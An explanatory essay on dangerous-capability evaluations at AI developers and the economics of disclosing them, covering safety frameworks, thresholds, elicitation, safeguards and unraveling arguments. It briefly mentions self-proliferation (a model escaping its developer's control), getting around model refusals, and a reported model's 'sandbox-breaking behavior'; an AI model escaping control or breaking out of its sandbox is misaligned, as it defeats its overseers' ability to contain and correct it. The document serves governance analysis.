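# Whether AI developers must disclose dangerous capabilities, and why the absence of a capability is hard to verify

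## What developers know about their models and others do not

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could materially help someone cause severe harm, such as giving expert-level assistance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Companies that train large AI models test for these abilities before release and, increasingly, during training. They run most of the tests themselves, on models not yet used outside the company, so they learn the results before governments, customers or the public do. They also largely decide how much of the results others see.

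Developers need to test their models because they do not choose a model's abilities one by one. A model picks up skills in training, and one that can find a flaw in a program in order to fix it can usually find the same flaw for an attacker. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made a case for testing that company safety policies still broadly follow. The group included academics and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argued that a developer must find out whether a model can cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to, and should base decisions about training, release and security on the answers. They defined extreme harm as something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their rule of thumb was that a developer should not wait for evidence of an actual attacker, but should treat a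 model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause such harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful ends itself.

*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities, among them persuasion, deception, political strategy and self-proliferation (a model's ability to escape its developer's control and keep itself running elsewhere). Companies work from shorter lists. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for deciding what to test and how to respond, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI research done by AI. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can identify a plausible route to severe harm, measure the capability, and show that the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion did not meet those criteria, and OpenAI handles it under other policies. OpenAI researches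 nuclear weapons risks but does not track them, because a full study would need classified information. OpenAI's results therefore cover only the capabilities it chose to test.

### Thresholds

Within each domain, a developer sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. It must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and while it is still developing a model that reaches Critical.

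| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic technical training real help in making a known weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or completes the making of a biological threat through connected equipment with no human involved |
| Cyberattack | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Unaided, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
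| AI research | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Other companies set their thresholds differently, so "below the threshold" can mean quite different things in two companies' reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the equivalent document for its Claude models, has two biological thresholds. The lower one is much like OpenAI's. The upper one is met if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose scarcity now holds back new weapons. The threshold for AI research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled or will double, plausibly because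 of automation. The policy's table of thresholds has no separate row for cyberattack, although Anthropic does test for that ability and restricts access to it.

Tying obligations to a model's level of ability goes back to the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company then promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

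### From a test to a decision

An evaluation tests what a model can do under stated conditions. It starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and by what steps. Experts then turn those steps into tasks. OpenAI's biological tests, for example, cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. In cybersecurity, the benchmark ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

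Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests on it, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper study with human experts, laboratory work or outside evaluators. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At Anthropic, the final decision is made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's policy.

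The scores inform these decisions but don't settle them. OpenAI's policy calls for a judgement based on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. The newsletter writer thezvi objected to this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, in November 2026, after reading the system card for Anthropic's newest models. (A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities, risks and tests.) He agreed that the model had not reached the upper biological threshold, but complained that nobody outside could tell what score would have put it over. The complaint is fair, because readers can't check whether a threshold has moved if the company names it only after seeing the score.

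In the summer of 2026, outsiders learned of each step in OpenAI's handling of its Astra model from the company's own announcements. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reported that tests of the unreleased model had led the company to conclude the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in cyberattack. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security controls, and planned tests with government agencies. Its policy calls for a halt to further development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The pause was narrower than that, though "cannot rule out" is not quite a finding that the model is Critical. On August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said it was rewriting the policy because its models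 were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. On September 3, it began to release the model as GPT-6 Astra, the first it had rated Critical in cybersecurity.

Since then OpenAI has added checkpoints. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI also disclosed that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra for more safety work. A developer can therefore know things about models that the public never gets to use.

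### How hard the testers tried

A model's score can depend heavily on elicitation as well as on the model itself. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some tasks when prompted to reason step by step. Shevlane and colleagues called this an example of capability overhang, in which a model has an ability that nobody has discovered yet.

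OpenAI tries to match what a capable attacker could get out of the model. Its testers use the most powerful settings and the best supporting software available. If the company plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), they should also retrain the model, since anyone could do so after release. OpenAI still treats the result of any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may turn out to do. A low score can result from a weak model or from weak testing. The developer knows roughly how much effort went into the testing, which a reader can't learn from the score alone.

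### The same model with and without safeguards

Most public models refuse dangerous requests because of their training or because a separate filter blocks the exchange. A test of the public version may therefore measure the refusals rather than the underlying ability. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) distinguish a "pre-mitigation" model, which refuses nothing, from the "post-mitigation" model that customers use. Pre-mitigation results indicate what someone could do with the model after stealing it or finding a way around the refusals. Testing the post-mitigation model indicates how well the safeguards work against the attacks that the testers thought of.

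The researchers tried the comparison on four models of the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models almost never refused. They then measured willingness with 39 open-ended questions that sounded dangerous. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70 to 75% of the chemistry questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10 to 15%. Models with the same knowledge can therefore call for different decisions. If 60% on the chemistry questions is considered too much knowledge, o1 might still be safe to offer through a controlled service, though not as a downloadable file, while GPT-4o would need better safeguards before any release. With 39 questions, 10 to 15% is about four to six answers, and the researchers did not claim a definitive safety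 assessment.

In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, available to a small number of trusted partners, has those safeguards lifted. The November versions are divided in the same way. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request in either field, Anthropic passes it to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A member of the public who tests Fable on those subjects therefore learns about the blocking and the older model, but very little about what the new model could do.

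### Who knows what, and what they would do with it

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else does. It knows every score, which tests failed, and how much elicitation was done, and it has access to the model without safeguards. Not all of its staff have all this information. Anthropic, for example, promises to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees and minimally redacted versions to the rest of its regular staff.

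Outside evaluators see what the developer lets them see. The UK government's AI Security Institute, the independent evaluator METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Such groups can catch mistakes, and developers like to cite them. In the system card for the 5.1 versions, Anthropic noted that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment. But an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic recognises this problem and says that, for formal reviews of its risk reports, it will avoid teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with companies like itself. Evaluators' access can also be limited. Bowen and colleagues found in early 2025 that outside evaluators and government agencies had mostly tested protected versions of models.

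Governments want the information to prepare defences, and perhaps to restrict the model. Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped on June 12, 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a third-party archive page. Anthropic has released newer versions since, but a developer deciding what to tell officials will remember this. Governments might also use a dangerous capability themselves. Shevlane and colleagues warned that published results could encourage new weapons programmes, and repeated an old remark that in the 1940s the most valuable secret of the nuclear bomb was that it could be built.

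Rivals would use the same results to judge whether they are ahead or behind. A company that finds itself behind may cut its own safety testing to catch up. To limit this, Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers tell each other only when a model has passed certain high thresholds, and withhold the details until release.

The public can read a model's system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers subjects from health advice to dangerous capabilities, and includes outside tests of the model's behaviour by the UK institute and Apollo Research, another evaluator. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its capability tests by domain and mostly by the threshold they relate to. Developers leave out some information for good reason, since would-be attackers can read system cards too. Anthropic lists public safety among its grounds for cutting material from its public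 risk reports, along with legal duties, privacy and the protection of trade secrets. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a cut protects the public or the company.

That public includes customers and investors, who often see a dangerous capability as good news. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench when tested without the public product's safeguards, compared with 78.5% for OpenAI's previous flagship. OpenAI had paused some work on Astra in August because of its skill in cyberattack. In September, OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, included the score in its opening paragraph, alongside the model's results in mathematics. Security teams also have uses for such skill. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said in a statement quoted by Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's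 results in scans for vulnerabilities. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* treated the new models' benchmark results as a boost to Anthropic before its expected stock market debut.

Developers have reasons both to publicize and to hide what their models can do. They would like customers to hear that a model is very good at finding software flaws, and regulators to hear that it is safe to sell, but a public report reaches both. Biology is probably different, at least for capabilities relevant to weapons, which few customers would pay for and which cause great fear. In every domain, a finding of "below the threshold" spares the developer the cost and delay of stronger safeguards.

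### Two questions

The first question is whether developers will reveal what they find. Economists have an argument, known as unraveling, that developers will do so even without a law, because an audience takes silence as a sign of bad news. The second question is whether anyone should believe a developer who reports looking for a dangerous capability and not finding one.

It is harder to verify that a model can't do something than that it can, because a single success proves that the capability exists. If a model has written a working attack on a particular program, a sceptic can run the attack without trusting the company or knowing how many earlier attempts failed. A claim that the model can't do something, or an inability claim, must hold for every prompt, every tool, any number of attempts and all further training, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Even if a developer reports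 a thousand failed attempts, the sceptic can reasonably ask whether the next one would succeed, given the history of GPT-3.

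## Why silence should be read as bad news, and when it is not

The argument that developers will reveal bad results without a law comes from the economics of ordinary goods. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a man who sells apples by the box. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He may write the exact number on the box, or "at least six apples", or nothing. He can't lie, because buyers will count the apples at home and hold him to the label. If he writes nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty, since with even three apples inside he could have written "at least three" and charged more. For the same reason, they should read "at least six" as exactly six. He gains nothing by being vague, so he may as well give the true number.

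Economists call such a label a verifiable disclosure, a statement the sender can withhold but not falsify, because the audience can check it. Grossman thought it fairly obvious that good sellers in a competitive market would use these disclosures to set themselves apart from bad ones, but he found it remarkable that even a monopolist with a poor product would have to make them. His result therefore applies even to a company alone at the frontier, with no rival whose disclosures could make its silence look bad.

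### How silence unravels

Suppose AI models come in five equally likely levels of safety, from 1 (the worst) to 5, and each developer knows its model's level. A developer can publish proof of the level or stay silent. Customers and regulators treat a developer better the safer they think its model is, so every developer wants them to think its level is as high as possible.

At first the audience has no reason to think silent developers differ from the rest, and assumes they are average, at level 3. Developers at levels 4 and 5 then lose by staying silent, so they publish. Only developers at levels 1 to 3 are still silent, and the average level of the silent group falls.

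| Levels still silent | How the audience reads silence | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

This chain of reasoning is called unraveling, and it leads every type of sender except the worst to reveal its information. The steps need not play out over time. An audience that thinks the matter through goes straight to the last row, and a developer that expects this publishes at once. A developer at level 1 can publish or stay silent, because the audience will place it at level 1 either way.

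In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about his product. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to report everything. Milgrom pointed out that this is a demanding condition, because the buyer must be able to check both the product data and the claim "I have reported everything I know".

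The argument therefore depends on several conditions. The audience must know that the sender has the information, and must be sceptical when the sender doesn't disclose it. Evidence must be free to provide and easy to check. The sender must also want to move everyone's opinion in the same direction. Selling apples meets these conditions quite well, but disclosing dangerous capabilities may meet none of them.

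Milgrom himself relaxed one condition by supposing that the buyer can take in only some of the data. If the salesman has 20 test results and the buyer has time for five, the salesman reports the best five. A sensible buyer assumes that each of the other 15 is no better than the worst of the five, but he doesn't learn what they were. Readers of a long system card are in much the same position if the developer chooses which results go in the summary.

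### Costs, and developers with nothing to report

Publishing a result can have legal or reputational consequences for a developer. At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants asked what would protect a developer from these consequences if it disclosed a risk before it had a remedy. They thought that without such protection, developers may have strong reasons to suppress the information. They also worried that very detailed disclosures could help people misuse a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists security risks and extra work among the drawbacks of sharing internal test results with outside evaluators, even confidentially.

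Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983 analysed the effect of a fixed cost of disclosure. Suppose safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1 instead of in five steps, and publishing has a cost c on the same scale. If every developer below some level t stays silent, the audience assumes a silent developer is at that group's average, t/2. A developer at t gets t − c by publishing and t/2 by staying silent. These are equal when t = 2c, so developers below 2c stay silent and the others publish. With a cost of 0.1, the bottom fifth stay silent, and the audience takes each of them to be at 0.1. With a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

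Silence is still bad news here, but it is a less precise signal. A developer at 0.01 and one at 0.19 look the same, which benefits the worse of the two.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) point out in *Random Disclosure Costs* that a cost doesn't always stop the unraveling. Suppose publishing costs a developer a tenth of the value of its safety level, t. It then keeps 0.9t by publishing and would get only 0.5t by joining the silent group, so it publishes however low t is. For dangerous capabilities, the cost is probably higher for less safe models, because the worst findings bring the most liability and are the most useful to attackers. If the cost falls steadily from 0.1 for the worst model to nothing for the best, the bottom sixth of developers stay silent. A fixed cost with the same average, 0.05, would silence only the bottom tenth.

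Bertomeu and colleagues also let the cost of disclosure vary between companies, with each company's cost known only to itself. The audience then can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or a high cost of disclosure. They fitted this version to managers' forecasts of their companies' earnings, and estimated that the costs were high on average and varied widely. Many of the published forecasts contained bad news, which should not happen if every company faces the same fixed cost.

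A different problem, which Dye analysed in 1985, arises if some developers have no results at all. A developer that never ran a test can't prove that it didn't, so a developer with a bad result can hide among those with none. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes this as pooling, and notes that the usual scepticism about silence is then misplaced, since a silent seller may have nothing to disclose.

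To see how much this matters, suppose that a developer has evidence with probability p. Silent developers are now a mixture. Some have no evidence, and their models average 0.5. The others have evidence that puts them somewhere below a cut-off t, and these average t/2. The cut-off is the level at which publishing and staying silent are equally good, so it must equal the average of the whole silent group:

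t = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

The cut-off is t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p, which is one third when p is 0.75. Half of all developers are then silent, a quarter because they have no results and a quarter because their results fall below the cut-off.

The cut-off falls only slowly as the share of developers with evidence, p, rises. It is 0.24 when p is 0.9, and even when p is 0.99, the worst 9% of developers with evidence can stay silent and be mistaken for developers that have none. The cut-off is higher when publishing is also costly. With p at 0.75 and a publication cost of 0.1, developers with evidence stay silent up to 0.44, compared with 0.2 if the cost were the only obstacle.

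For a large AI company, p differs from test to test. Nobody doubts that OpenAI tests its models for help with biological weapons. Outsiders are much less sure whether a company has run a particular laboratory study, or has retrained a model to bring out its full ability. A company could reduce this doubt by announcing in advance which tests it will run. The announcement would reveal no results, but it would make later silence about any of those tests harder to excuse.

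### The choice not to test

Developers also decide whether to gather evidence at all. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) traces this point to a 1985 paper by Matthews and Postlewaite, in which a seller may avoid learning about his product so that nobody can later demand the information.

A law that requires disclosure can make it more attractive not to test. Suppose testing is free and outsiders can't see whether a developer has done it. Without a law, a developer gains nothing by refusing to test, because the audience will assume it tested and disliked the result. It may as well test and publish. Now suppose a well-enforced law makes every developer publish whatever results it has. A silent developer must then have no results, so the audience assigns it the average, 0.5. Testing would also bring 0.5 on average, but the developer would risk having to publish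 a bad result. If testing costs anything, or if the developer dislikes risk, it will prefer not to test.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) likewise warn that requiring firms to disclose product risks, and holding them liable if they don't, can reduce their incentive to research and test their products. But less testing is not always a loss. Shavell (1994) found in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable when sellers are the ones acquiring it.

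The example with p at 0.75 shows where the excess comes from. A developer with a test result can publish a good result and hide a bad one, so it gets 0.56 on average, while a developer without one gets 0.33. Because of this private gain, which mandatory disclosure removes, a developer would pay up to 0.22 for a test even if the test did nothing to improve the model.

A later paper, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, finds that Shavell's conclusion is less general: mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best possible outcome if owners already know more than buyers before investigating. AI developers usually do know more before testing, because they have watched the model in training and used it. A company with private reasons to expect a bad result would be the most likely to skip the test.

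The effect of a disclosure law also depends on how the information can be used. Shavell distinguished mere foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of the thing sold. A test for a dangerous capability gives the second kind, because a developer that finds the capability can restrict access or add safeguards. Most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have been harmed, and neither the developer nor its customers take that fully into account. A disclosure law that led companies to test less would therefore do more damage here than in an ordinary market. The obvious remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure of the results, though legislators would then have to define an adequate test.

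### Audiences with opposite interests

Grossman's apple seller faces buyers who all want more apples, but an AI developer's customers and regulators can want opposite things, as they do with skill at cyberattacks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) similarly contrasts capability results, which help companies sell their models, with risk results, which could expose the companies to lawsuits.

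Silence is hard to interpret when a developer has two audiences and they don't know which one it cares about more. When everyone does know, unraveling can still happen, because silence suggests a weak model if the developer cares more about its customers and a dangerous one if it cares more about regulators.

Suppose that half of developers want to look as capable as possible, half want to look as harmless as possible, and nobody outside can tell them apart. Model ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. If the audience assumes that a silent developer's model scores 0.5, developers who want to look capable will publish any score above 0.5 and hide the rest, while those who want to look harmless will do the reverse. The unpublished scores then come from weak models in the first group and strong models in the second, and they average 0.5, as the audience assumed. Half of all developers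 stay silent, and their silence tells the audience nothing about the average level of danger. This can happen even if every developer has evidence of its model's ability and can publish it at no cost.

*Information Unraveling Revisited* (Celik, 2014) covers a case where buyers differ in taste, for example in how sweet they like their wine. The seller doesn't know a given buyer's taste, only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. He may do best with a vague report of the wine's sweetness, such as "somewhere from 0.3 to 0.7". The buyer can work out that the wine is at one end of that range or the other, because a seller whose wine was nearer the middle would have given a narrower range. She learns how far the wine is from the middle but not whether it is sweet or dry, so the information unravels only in part.

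Unraveling can also fail with a single audience, if that audience would use full information to take everything the sender might gain. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, give the example of a buyer who could prove to a monopolist exactly how much she values his product. She has no reason to, because he would charge her that amount. They show that in such cases almost any degree of disclosure, from none to complete, can be an equilibrium. A developer would be in the buyer's position if a regulator responded to every precise disclosure by imposing the strictest conditions the developer could bear. Regulators who want candid reports may have to let companies gain something by making them.

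### When only danger can be proved

In all these examples, a developer with evidence can prove exactly how capable its model is. Evaluations can't provide that proof, because they can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

This one-sidedness would not matter if the audience wanted the ability. Buyers want apples, so Grossman's seller only needs to prove statements like "there are at least six apples", never "there are at most six". But suppose that the boxes may also contain rotten apples, and that buyers have no way to search a whole box. The seller can prove that there are at least four rotten apples by showing four, but if there are none, he has no way to prove it. A seller with 40 rotten apples could show them all, but doing so would be against his interest.

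In the example with five safety levels, the audience again begins by reading silence as level 3. Developers at levels 4 and 5 would like to correct this but can't prove that their models are safer. Developers at levels 1 and 2 could prove how dangerous their models are, but they would be worse off for doing so. No one discloses, so the average of the silent group stays at 3, and the audience is right to keep reading silence that way.

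More scepticism would not help. If the audience treated every silent developer as level 1, it would be wrong about four in five of them, and the safe ones could not change its mind. In the original argument, suspicion is justified because a good sender could easily have dispelled it.

The result resembles what economists call the lemons problem, after George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad and pay the same for both. A developer at level 5 gets no more credit than one at level 1, so developers have little commercial reason to spend money removing a dangerous capability, for example by leaving certain material out of the training data, unless they can find another way to show that the removal worked.

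Developers should have a much stronger incentive to disclose capabilities that customers want. Once OpenAI had published Astra's ExploitBench score, a rival that published none would lead customers to suspect that its model was worse. Commercial pressure can therefore lead developers to disclose evidence of cyberattack skills without any law, at least where that pressure outweighs the fear of regulation. Few customers want help with biological weapons, so developers with evidence that their models can provide it would rather hide that evidence. Developers whose models lack the capability would like to say so, but they can't prove it.

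A thousand failed attempts by skilled testers make it less likely that a model has an ability, and how much less depends on how hard they tried. A careful developer can therefore distinguish itself somewhat from a careless one by publishing its testing methods along with the failed attempts. But this can only partly convince the audience, and only if they are able to judge the methods.

Grossman suggested that sellers who can't prove quality could offer a warranty instead. It may be hard to verify how well a car is made but easy to see whether it breaks down, so the maker of a good car can offer a full warranty, and buyers will suspect anyone who offers less. An AI developer could promise to pay for any harm that someone causes with its model's help, which would cost little if the model really lacked the dangerous capability. This might work for small, traceable harms. But a warranty is worth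 only as much as the company can pay, and no company could compensate for the tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues counted as extreme harm. It may also be impossible to show whether an attacker relied on that model, another model or a textbook.

A duty to disclose has a clearer purpose when developers can prove that a dangerous capability exists but not that it is absent than it had in Grossman's market, where sellers would have disclosed anyway. It can make dangerous developers reveal proof they would rather withhold. If the authorities can detect concealment, the audience can then infer from silence that a developer found nothing, and safe developers benefit because they are no longer confused with those who found something. But a developer can also find nothing by testing lightly, so the duty rewards weak elicitation, which is harder to notice than a missing test. The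 law therefore needs a standard for how hard developers must look.

### How people read silence

Even where good senders have proof, the argument holds only if the audience notices when proof is missing. Some people won't know that there was anything to ask about. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist that is less likely to disclose a product's bad effects when more of its consumers are unaware that such effects are possible. In the earlier example, safety levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and evidence is free and perfect. If half of the audience always takes silence to mean a safety level of 0.5 while the other half reasons correctly, the bottom third of developers can stay silent without loss.

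Jin and colleagues measured how sceptical people are of silence. They had 324 subjects, mostly undergraduates, play 45 rounds of a game in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each round, a computer paired the subjects anonymously and drew a number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, which it showed only to the sender. The sender could report the number or leave the message blank, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were closer, and senders earned more when the receivers guessed higher. If everyone had reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom supposed, senders would have reported every number above 1, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever they saw a blank.

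Senders came close to full unraveling at the top of the range, reporting more than 90% of 4s and 5s and about 80% of 3s. But they reported only 44.5% of 2s, while full unraveling requires 100%. They reported 11% of 1s, for which both reporting and staying silent are consistent with the theory.

Receivers made this possible by guessing too high when they saw a blank. Those who had received no feedback on earlier rounds guessed about 2.25 on average, although the hidden numbers averaged less than 2. Hiding a 2 therefore didn't hurt the sender, and hiding a 1 raised the guess by most of a point. The senders seem to have understood this, since those in the sessions without feedback were close to the truth when asked afterwards what receivers had guessed on seeing a blank.

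| Condition | Average hidden number | Average guess | Hidden number, last 15 rounds | Guess, last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 1.73 | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 1.80 | 2.28 | 1.67 | 2.09 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.46 | 1.50 |

Receivers' main mistake was to underestimate how selective senders were. They estimated that senders had reported 27 to 32% of the 2s, when the true figures were 42 to 50%, depending on the condition. Overestimating how often senders hide their 2s makes a blank seem less alarming than it is. Jin and colleagues also estimated how naive each receiver was, and most were close to either properly sceptical or treating a blank as no information at all. Such an audience is more like the half-and-half case above than one in which everyone is slightly too trusting.

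Several things that might have made receivers less naive did not. Receivers who had also played as senders, and had hidden low numbers themselves, still guessed too high. When the researchers multiplied the stakes by ten for one final guess, receivers did about as badly as before. Showing people how often everyone in their session had reported and hidden each number did not improve their later guesses, which if anything rose slightly. Receivers also guessed too high in a version with ten numbers instead of five.

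When the experimenters told receivers the true number after every round, the gap between guess and truth had almost closed by the last 15 rounds, and senders were reporting more of their 2s. Jin and colleagues concluded that markets may approach full disclosure for products whose quality soon becomes obvious, such as a crunchy cereal, but not for something like the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen.

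A dangerous capability is much more like the kitchen, because if a developer stays silent about one, outsiders may not learn for years whether it existed, and may never learn if nobody uses it to cause harm. A government doesn't get 45 quick rounds in which to learn from wrong guesses about biological weapons. But regulators and security researchers may start out warier than undergraduates playing for about $27, and they can ask a company directly why a result is missing. The experiment is better evidence about the general public, whose reaction the unraveling argument also relies on when no law requires disclosure.

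Ordinary markets show the same pattern. Jin and colleagues cite research finding that many restaurants didn't post their hygiene grades until they had to, universities publicized mainly the rankings in which they did well, and many foods carried no nutritional information before the law required it. Film studios tend to withhold their weaker films from critics until release, and audiences don't fully infer that these films are weaker. These examples can't show which condition failed, since a restaurant might have several reasons not to post its grade. The laboratory result is useful here because disclosure was free and everyone knew that the sender was informed, yet unraveling was still incomplete.

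### Partial disclosure in a market for AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people choose among AI systems they know little about. Each of the 330 participants, recruited online, made 30 decisions about whether skin images showed signs of cancer, whether to approve loan applications, and whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, they could rely on themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15% of the time. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

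The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were lemons (three, six or nine) and what participants could see. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. A seventh condition, with nine lemons, added a score for the quality of each system's training data, so participants could use the two scores together to identify the good system with certainty. This condition had 30 participants, and the others had 50 each.

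The experiment shows how well an audience uses imperfect evidence. It doesn't test unraveling, because the simulated sellers had no choice about what to disclose. Every system with a low accuracy score was a lemon, but a high score was weaker evidence of a good system when lemons were more common. With three lemons in the pool, seven of the eight high-scoring systems were good, but with nine lemons, only one in four was. A developer's statement that it tested for a dangerous capability and found none has the same weakness as a high score, because tests will also find nothing in some models that have the capability.

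Partial disclosure helped people pick better systems when they delegated, but it did not change how often they delegated. Per task of ten decisions, they earned the equivalent of about 1.2 more correct answers with three lemons in the pool and 0.8 more with six. With nine lemons, the gain was small and not statistically significant, even though participants still chose lemons less often than people who saw no scores.

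Participants who saw no scores learned little from experience. They found out after every decision whether it had been right, but they still overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Feedback worked much better in Jin and colleagues' experiment, where receivers learned the hidden number itself. Here participants learned only whether one answer was correct, and the researchers replaced the pool of systems after each decision. That is closer to the experience of someone using AI products, who can notice a wrong answer without learning much about what the company left out.

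Full disclosure produced the largest gain, about three more correct answers per task than no disclosure when the number of lemons was the same. Participants with full disclosure could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 58% of their decisions. Missing information was therefore only part of the problem. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI.

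## What AI companies publish when no law makes them

Until the end of 2025, almost no law required AI developers to publish the results of testing their models for dangerous capabilities. Those years are therefore a rough test of the unraveling argument outside laboratory experiments. If the argument held for AI companies, those with reassuring results would have published them promptly, and everyone would have assumed the worst about the rest. Most of the leading companies had also promised to publish, which should have encouraged disclosure by making silence easier to notice.

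### The promises

In July 2023, Google and other leading companies told the White House that they would publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes the terms, under which the reports would cover the companies' safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as it was responsible to disclose them. In October 2023, companies including Google accepted a G7 code of conduct with a similar duty to report what their systems can and can't do.

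At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to be open about how they did their safety evaluations. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they were to share the withheld details with their home governments. Elon Musk's company xAI signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025).

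Under these promises, a company could decide for itself whether a model was more powerful than the state of the art and what was responsible to disclose. The White House pledge also didn't clearly set a deadline. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* notes that some people read the pledge as not requiring a company to publish the report at launch.

### Three releases in 2025

| Model | Released | Safety report | Company's explanation |
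|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March | Six pages, April 16 | The model was a preview, and a fuller report would follow |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | Eight pages, dated August 20 | None given when asked |

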